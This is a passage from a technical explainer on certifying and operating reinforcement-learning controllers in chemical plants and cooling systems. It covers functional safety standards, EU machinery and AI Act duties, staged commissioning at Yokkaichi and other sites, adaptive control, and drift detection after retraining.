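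A third option is to run several networks and compare their outputs. TR 5469 recommends making the networks different by using separate teams, training data or sensors. Retraining the same network with a new random seed gives weaker protection, because both versions may have learned from a simulator that left out warm feed.

### TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508

The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that guard a system using AI, and AI used to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Engineers are to use it together with an ordinary functional safety standard. A joint working group of the international committees for AI and functional safety is developing the specification,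 according to BSI, the British standards body. The committee vote on Part 3, which covers examples, closed on 10 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

IEC 61508 will refer to this specification. A draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the standard's third edition to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440, but does not list class III software. A note says engineers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore offer a SIL-rated processor running a class III policy, but the rating would not be evidence that the policy is safe.

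The 2010 edition has no such classes. Its software part mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. According to Gofore, the third edition, unlike this one, makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but does not go into detail. "Non-deterministic" is a loose description, because a frozen network without random draws always gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is predicting its output for untested inputs.

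The final votes on Part 1 (general requirements), Part 2 (hardware) and Part 5 (choice of SIL) of the next edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. All three parts are still in development, so the 2010 edition remains in force. In late 2025, Gofore expected the main parts to become official in 2027. Practice in process plants may take longer to change, because the current IEC 61511 is based on the 2010 edition (IEC, 2016).

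Machine builders often use IEC 62061 instead. It covers safety-related control systems on machines, including those that act continuously. But the March 2026 version, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), does not cover the design of complex programmable subsystems. A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network in a machine's safety function would therefore need another standard for the network itself, most obviously IEC 61508.

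### European law and official guidance

Certification to IEC 61508 does not establish that a product is legal in the European Union, and Gofore points out that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive. The two most important EU laws for learned controllers are the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines, and the AI Act, which adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These additional requirements include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight.

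The Machinery Regulation requires a third party to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, as well as such systems built into a machine if they perform a safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a policy that stops learning before sale is covered. A manufacturer who plans to avoid the assessment by freezing the policy should first get confirmation that a frozen policy is not covered.

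*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) changed the AI Act's dates and definitions in July 2026.

| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment; AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

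The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than eliminating them, and says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply.

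For regulated products, a component is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

A policy that only saves energy on the reactor does not meet the first test, because under the amendment optimising performance is not in itself a safety function. It may still meet the second, because if it controls the valve directly, its worst mistake takes the reactor past the limit in six minutes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise exempts optimisation only where a failure poses no risk to health or safety.

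The definition does not specify whether to judge that failure with or without the trip in place. A supplier would argue that a working trip prevents the danger, but a cautious regulator could reply that trips sometimes fail. A supplier has a much stronger case if its policy only moves setpoints within a safe band, because the policy's failure then can't endanger anyone unless something else fails too.

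CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate give less specific guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical plant. They ask operators to understand the AI, justify its use in the plant, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They also advise against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions. Their guidance doesn't assign SILs or set failure rates, so following it cannot replace an assessment under IEC 61511. Human oversight also has to be fast enough for the hazard. On the reactor, a person can approve a new setpoint band but is too slow to catch a valve fault.

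### Proof, test statistics or process

Assessors and researchers disagree about which evidence should count most when the safety function contains a learned part. Functional safety has traditionally relied on process evidence for software. This is reasonable because most design errors start as missing requirements or uncontrolled changes, and a disciplined process catches many of them. But this approach assumes that the code has a written specification to meet, and TR 5469 acknowledges that machine learning is driven more by data than by a specification. A team could document every step of training and still produce the faulty two-unit policy, which gives too little cooling at 10 °C.

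Supporters of statistical evidence would test the finished function instead. This is more manageable for a function that acts on demand than for a continuous controller. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is within the upper limit for SIL 1 takes 29 test demands without a failure. SIL 2 takes 299 and SIL 3 takes 2,995. A simulator can run these quickly, but the result depends on whether the simulated demands resemble the real ones, which TR 5469 names as a key assumption. It also says that such tests give no hard upper bound on the error rate, only a bound with a stated confidence.

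TR 5469 suggests including rare but severe events more often in the test data, in proportion to their risk. As in a search for failures, the share of failed tests then differs from the failure rate in real use. Suppose warm feed accounts for 1% of real demands and half of the tests, and the policy fails on 2% of the warm tests and no others. It fails 1% of all tests but only 0.02% of real demands. An engineer who reports the first figure may reject a good function. Testing too little warm feed is more dangerous because it can make the failure rate look lower than it is.

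A mathematical proof avoids sampling, and TR 5469 uses failure-rate targets for core functions where an absolute proof isn't possible. This suggests that proof is preferred, although TR 5469 does not rank the three kinds of evidence. However, a proof applies to a model, which may not match the plant. Verifiers can also contain errors, as most tools did in the competition run by Ladner and colleagues, so an assessor has to treat the verifier as a safety-related tool.

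For a component as simple as the reactor's filter, the proof should be the main evidence, because it covers every state in the set and an assessor can check it by hand. Plant data have to support the growth factor and the disturbance bound, and ordinary software review has to confirm that the code matches the formula. For a large policy with no proof and no filter, the evidence has to come from statistical testing, and Gofore says it is still quite open how much testing is enough. Until a standard specifies an amount, the developer and the assessor have to agree on one case by case.

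## Commissioning the controller and changing it later

An assessor approves one version of a controller for one plant, but both the controller and the plant change over time. Even the first version needs evidence that engineers can gather only on the real plant, so they usually give a learned controller authority in stages.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. PID and more advanced automatic control had not managed this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes four stages:

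1. *Simulator training.* The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. The algorithm was FKDPP, which the control company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.
2. *Engineering review.* Engineers checked the policy's actions, its safety and the likely energy saving. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the saving was unclear, they went back to training.
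3. *Advice.* For six months the policy only proposed valve settings. Operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's ordinary control system.
4. *Direct control.* The policy moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

The policy ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The trial's results therefore also reflect decisions to let the AI continue.

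By September 2026 the technology had been in routine use for more than four years, through maintenance shutdowns, outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and daily changes in feed. As calculated earlier, even four years without a failure is too short to demonstrate SIL 1. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said the AI was "never the only safety barrier" and did not base the safety argument on its operating record.

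The reported steam saving is about 40%. A footnote in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023) gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, so the figure is not a comparison with a newly designed PID or MPC controller. All these accounts come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The accounts do not include counts of alarms or of times the policy reached its limits.

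The four years also cover more than one policy. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, while according to Yokogawa's case study, a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both can be true, but the long record belongs to a later version than the one that passed the 35-day trial.

Yokogawa has since made the method a standard product. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that the November 2026 release of the company's CENTUM control system runs such policies as a block inside the field controller, and that operators monitor this block like a PID loop. This makes a policy easier to install, but it also puts the policy on the same hardware as the ordinary loops, so one hardware fault could disable both the policy and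 its fallback.

### Fadhili and the cooling plants

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated FKDPP policies control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa introduced them section by section in three phases, after training and evaluation in a simulator. The policies work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Initially, use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. The announcement, published in Gas Processing News as *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, does not give the hours of operation or the baseline. Having several policies also makes later changes harder, because retraining one changes the plant that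 the others have to control.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traces Google's work on data centre cooling to a 2016 system that only made recommendations. Its successor controlled the cooling directly. According to Cooling Post, it chose actions in the cloud every five minutes, and the data centre's local control system verified them before carrying them out.

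Sources disagree on whether this was RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL, for lack of a public primary source. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes its own RL algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. The 2022 algorithm scores up to 100,000 candidate actions by their predicted effect over the next 15 minutes and usually picks the best. This method is also close to MPC with a learned model.

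That study covered a university chiller plant and a mixed-use building, not data centres. The policy alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site and used 9% and 13% less energy. Code guaranteed that the policy's actions stayed within 59 limits. Another 24 limits, on measurements such as water temperature, relied on the learned model's predictions and were not guaranteed. If the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, control returned automatically to the rule-based controller. A person then had to switch the policy back on.

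*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from a commercial data centre in China. The policy learned only from recorded data, without a simulator or trial and error on the plant, and ran for a total of over 2,000 hours in 2024. The operator first let it control four of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them, keeping the rest under PID control at each stage. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations, although the reward merely penalised high temperatures and there was no hard constraint.

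The policy used 14–21% less energy than the PID controllers, measured as the air units' consumption relative to the servers'. It tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly further. The measure excludes any extra energy needed to chill and pump the water, which Zhan and colleagues expect to be marginal.

Even after such deployments, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) still lists data needs, safety during exploration and interpretability as obstacles to RL in this field. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes work in which a policy first imitated an existing controller and a later step corrected the policy's actions. This led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward.

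### Three ways for a conventional controller to adapt

Vendors often call a controller "adaptive" because it copes with varied conditions, which a frozen policy can also do. For example, the fixed rule u = 1.1x applies more cooling when the reactor warms up. A controller that keeps learning changes the rule itself, so its response to 9 °C may be different tomorrow. The public accounts of the Yokkaichi column describe successive versions of a model rather than one that learned while it ran the plant.

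Engineers can also change the rule of a conventional controller. The simplest way is to retune it by measuring the plant again and changing a few constants. If ageing equipment raises the reactor's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.15, repeating the one-line proof shows that the rule u = 0.5x now keeps the temperature within 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 °C of the setpoint instead of 2.5 °C.

With *gain scheduling*, the engineer sets the constants in advance and the controller selects among them using a measured condition. Suppose the reactor makes two products, with growth factors of 1.1 and 1.2. Gains of 0.5 and 0.6 give the same closed-loop factor of 0.6 for both. The engineer can check each entry separately, but must also check the switch between them. The invariant set is ±10 °C for the first product and ±5 °C for the second. If the plant switches from the first to the second at 8 °C and the disturbance stays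 at +1, the reactor crosses its limit in seven minutes despite full cooling. The schedule therefore needs a rule that permits the switch only within 5 °C of the setpoint. The schedule also can't respond to a change that no sensor measures, such as slow fouling of the cooling jacket.

*Adaptive control* adjusts the constants continuously from the error. On the reactor, the rule could be u = kx, with k increasing by 0.001x² every minute. Using this rule doesn't require knowing the growth factor. Suppose k starts at 0, the deviation x starts at 1 °C and there is no disturbance. The deviation grows to a little over 3 °C, then shrinks as k rises, and k settles at about 0.2.

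Disturbances make this scheme fail because they keep the temperature from staying exactly at the setpoint, so k keeps rising. With random disturbances between −1 and 1, k rises from 0.2 to 2.1 in about three days, and at 2.1 the loop becomes unstable. If each reading arrives a minute late, the loop is unstable above a gain of 1, which k reaches in about ten hours. The delay is an example of *unmodelled dynamics*, plant behaviour that the design left out. Adaptive schemes are known to become unstable under such conditions, even when they have a proof for the plant as modelled.

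Vernade and colleagues list the usual remedies, including small adaptation steps, a dead zone that stops adaptation when the error is small, and projection, which keeps the constants within a chosen range. Restricting k to between 0.2 and 0.7 keeps the reactor's loop stable with or without the one-minute delay. If readings arrive on time, the clipped rule also keeps the reactor within the ±10 °C invariant set for every gain in that range, even if k changes every minute. The engineer can therefore prove safety once for the whole range and let k adapt freely within it.

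### Adaptive control beneath a learned policy

Vernade and colleagues also put adaptive control underneath an RL policy. They trained a SAC policy to make the simulated Half-Cheetah robot run, froze it and deployed it for a million steps. After 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in all six joints, as might happen after lubrication. The frozen policy's performance dropped sharply, because the torques it had learned no longer suited the joints.

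In the second arrangement, the policy chose target angles and a simple controller turned them into torques. With fixed gains, this did only slightly better than the first arrangement after the change. The adaptive version first used 200,000 steps of normal running to fit a linear model of how each joint should respond. It then adjusted one gain per joint to restore that response, and the robot ran well again with the same frozen policy.

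Vernade and colleagues used a very small adaptation step size, 10⁻⁷, because the joints' neglected nonlinear behaviour would otherwise have caused instability, and they limited the range of the adapted gain. They also replaced the usual tracking error with a one-step prediction error, so the theoretical guarantees no longer applied. This is a promising demonstration on one simulated robot. They suggest the same structure for chemical plants with varying loads and feeds, but have not tested it there.

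On the reactor, the engineer would have to verify the two levels together. Suppose the policy may choose a setpoint r within 3 °C of normal and the adaptive rule is u = k(x − r). The range of 0.2 to 0.7 for k is then no longer safe, because with r = 3, k = 0.2 and a steady disturbance of +1, the temperature climbs past 15 °C. If k must stay between 0.4 and 0.7, the deviation never exceeds 7.4 °C, whatever the policy and the adaptation do.

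### Learning on the plant

The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested kept learning on the real equipment. It retrained its prediction model every day on all the data so far. In 5% of decisions, it tried an action that looked promising but whose outcome was uncertain. It made a decision every five minutes, so this happened about 14 times a day. These trial actions had to stay within the same limits as all its other actions.

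Luo and colleagues had good reason to explore, because the rule-based controller's records repeated many of the same settings. A model trained on those records learned to predict from the plant's state alone, without using the actions. Its predictions looked accurate but did not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Choosing better inputs fixed part of the problem. To fix the rest, they had to train only on the learned policy's own data, leaving out about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

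Continued learning can also hide a fault. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at exactly 45 °F. This saves energy, but once a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the model learned the new relationship. In a building this would cause some discomfort, but on a reactor the same kind of routine maintenance could create a hazard.

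Daily retraining also prevents any version from building up a long operating record, because each runs for only 24 hours. A year without incidents is evidence about 365 controllers and the process that produces them. Release tests do not fully solve this, because even at 99% confidence, three or four inadequate versions a year could pass in the worst case.

Some methods have safety proofs, such as Goodall's recovery shield and the bounds by Mestres and colleagues on successive policies, but every step or update uses up part of a fixed risk allowance. According to Vernade and colleagues, designing efficient exploration that guarantees stability and safety is an open problem. For a hazardous plant, the practical choice today is to collect data online and retrain offline. Freezing each version also keeps approval simpler, because the legal position of "self-evolving" safety components is unsettled.

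### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining affects each kind of guarantee differently, and so does a change to the plant.

| Evidence | After the policy is retrained | After the plant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set enforced by a filter | Still valid | Recompute the set |
| Robust MPC theorem | Not affected, if MPC uses no learned part | Recompute the tube and terminal set |
| Proof about a network's weights | Void, so run the verifier again | Void, so update the model and run it again |
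| Statistical test in a simulator | Void, so test again on fresh scenarios | Void until the simulator matches the plant |
| Expected-cost budget from constrained RL | Measure the cost of the new policy | Measure it again under the new conditions |
| Record of clean operation | Starts again | Starts again, unless the change can't affect safety |

The first row gives the strongest practical reason to use a filter on a plant whose policy will change often. An engineer could retrain the reactor's policy every night without affecting the filter's guarantee, but the guarantee would no longer hold if the growth factor rose.

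Updating a model while the controller runs can leave MPC without a valid plan, because the argument that one always exists assumes that successive plans use the same model. If the reactor is at 9 °C when an engineer changes the model's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.12, the new invariant set ends at 8.3 °C, so a robust controller finds no valid plan. The old plan was no safer, because the plant had already changed. The best time to load a new model is when the reactor is close to its setpoint.

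### Detecting drift

The first step in managing a change is to detect it, which the reactor's program can do by comparing each reading with the prediction 1.1x − u. The difference should stay between −1 and 1. A difference outside this range means that the model, the disturbance bound, the sensor or the valve is wrong, and is enough reason to fall back.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the growth factor rises to 1.15, the prediction at 1 °C is wrong by only 0.05 °C, which is too small to distinguish from the disturbance. Under the rule u = 0.5x, a statistical estimate of the growth factor needs about a day and a half of readings to detect this change reliably. Under the tighter rule u = 1.1x, it needs about two and a half days, because the temperature stays closer to the setpoint and the readings are less informative.

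Some changes can't be identified from normal operation. Under u = 0.5x, a growth factor of 1.15 with a healthy valve and a growth factor of 1.1 with a valve that delivers only 90% of its cooling both give x′ = 0.65x + w. The readings are identical, but the invariant set is ±6.7 °C in the first case and ±8 °C in the second. To tell them apart, the engineer has to add small test movements of the valve, called *excitation*. Until then, the safe assumption is the smaller set.

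Plants also change suddenly. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose efficiency over months or years as their heat exchangers foul, then regain it at once after cleaning. Recalibrating a sensor or installing new control software can also cause a sudden change. Engineers know the dates of these events, so they should start the check then instead of waiting for an alarm.

### From fallback to release

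When a check fails, a simpler controller takes over, which must be safe on the changed plant and from its current state. On the reactor, u = 0.5x tolerates a growth factor of 1.15, so it can run while engineers investigate. The previous version of the policy is a riskier fallback. The Yokkaichi team plans to return to its current model if a new one fails, which makes sense if the new model is at fault, but not if the plant has changed since the old one passed its tests. Where the fallback is manual control, operators need practice, because they may have lost the habit of moving those valves after years of automatic operation.

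The engineers then correct the simulator and retrain offline. They should include data from the changed plant and deliberately vary some of the actions, so that the model does not learn to ignore the effects of actions.

Re-verification repeats every check whose result the change has invalidated. Tests of known physical relationships are a useful addition. Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen of these, such as how energy use should change when one chiller runs instead of two at low load. They combined the results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They accepted a larger average prediction error to get a model that captured these relationships correctly.

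The new policy then runs in shadow mode, where its proposals are only logged. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, places this step after simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests and before a phased release. Shadow mode is good at finding missing sensors, wrong units and late data, but it can't show how the plant would respond to the proposals. For example, the log would not reveal that u = 1.1x makes the reactor oscillate when readings arrive a minute late, because the old controller keeps the temperature steady. The six months of typed-in advice at Yokkaichi tested the plant's response better, because the accepted settings reached the plant.

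Zhan and colleagues could release the policy to a few cooling units at a time. The reactor has only one valve, so its engineers would widen the policy's setpoint band in stages instead. With the rule u = 0.5(x − r) underneath and accurate readings, a band of 0.5 °C keeps the deviation within 3.2 °C. Widening the band to 1.5 °C raises the bound to 4.4 °C, and the full 3 °C gives the 6.25 °C calculated earlier. At each stage the engineers compare the readings with the bound. If a reading exceeds it, one of the assumptions is wrong, and they return the policy to shadow mode.
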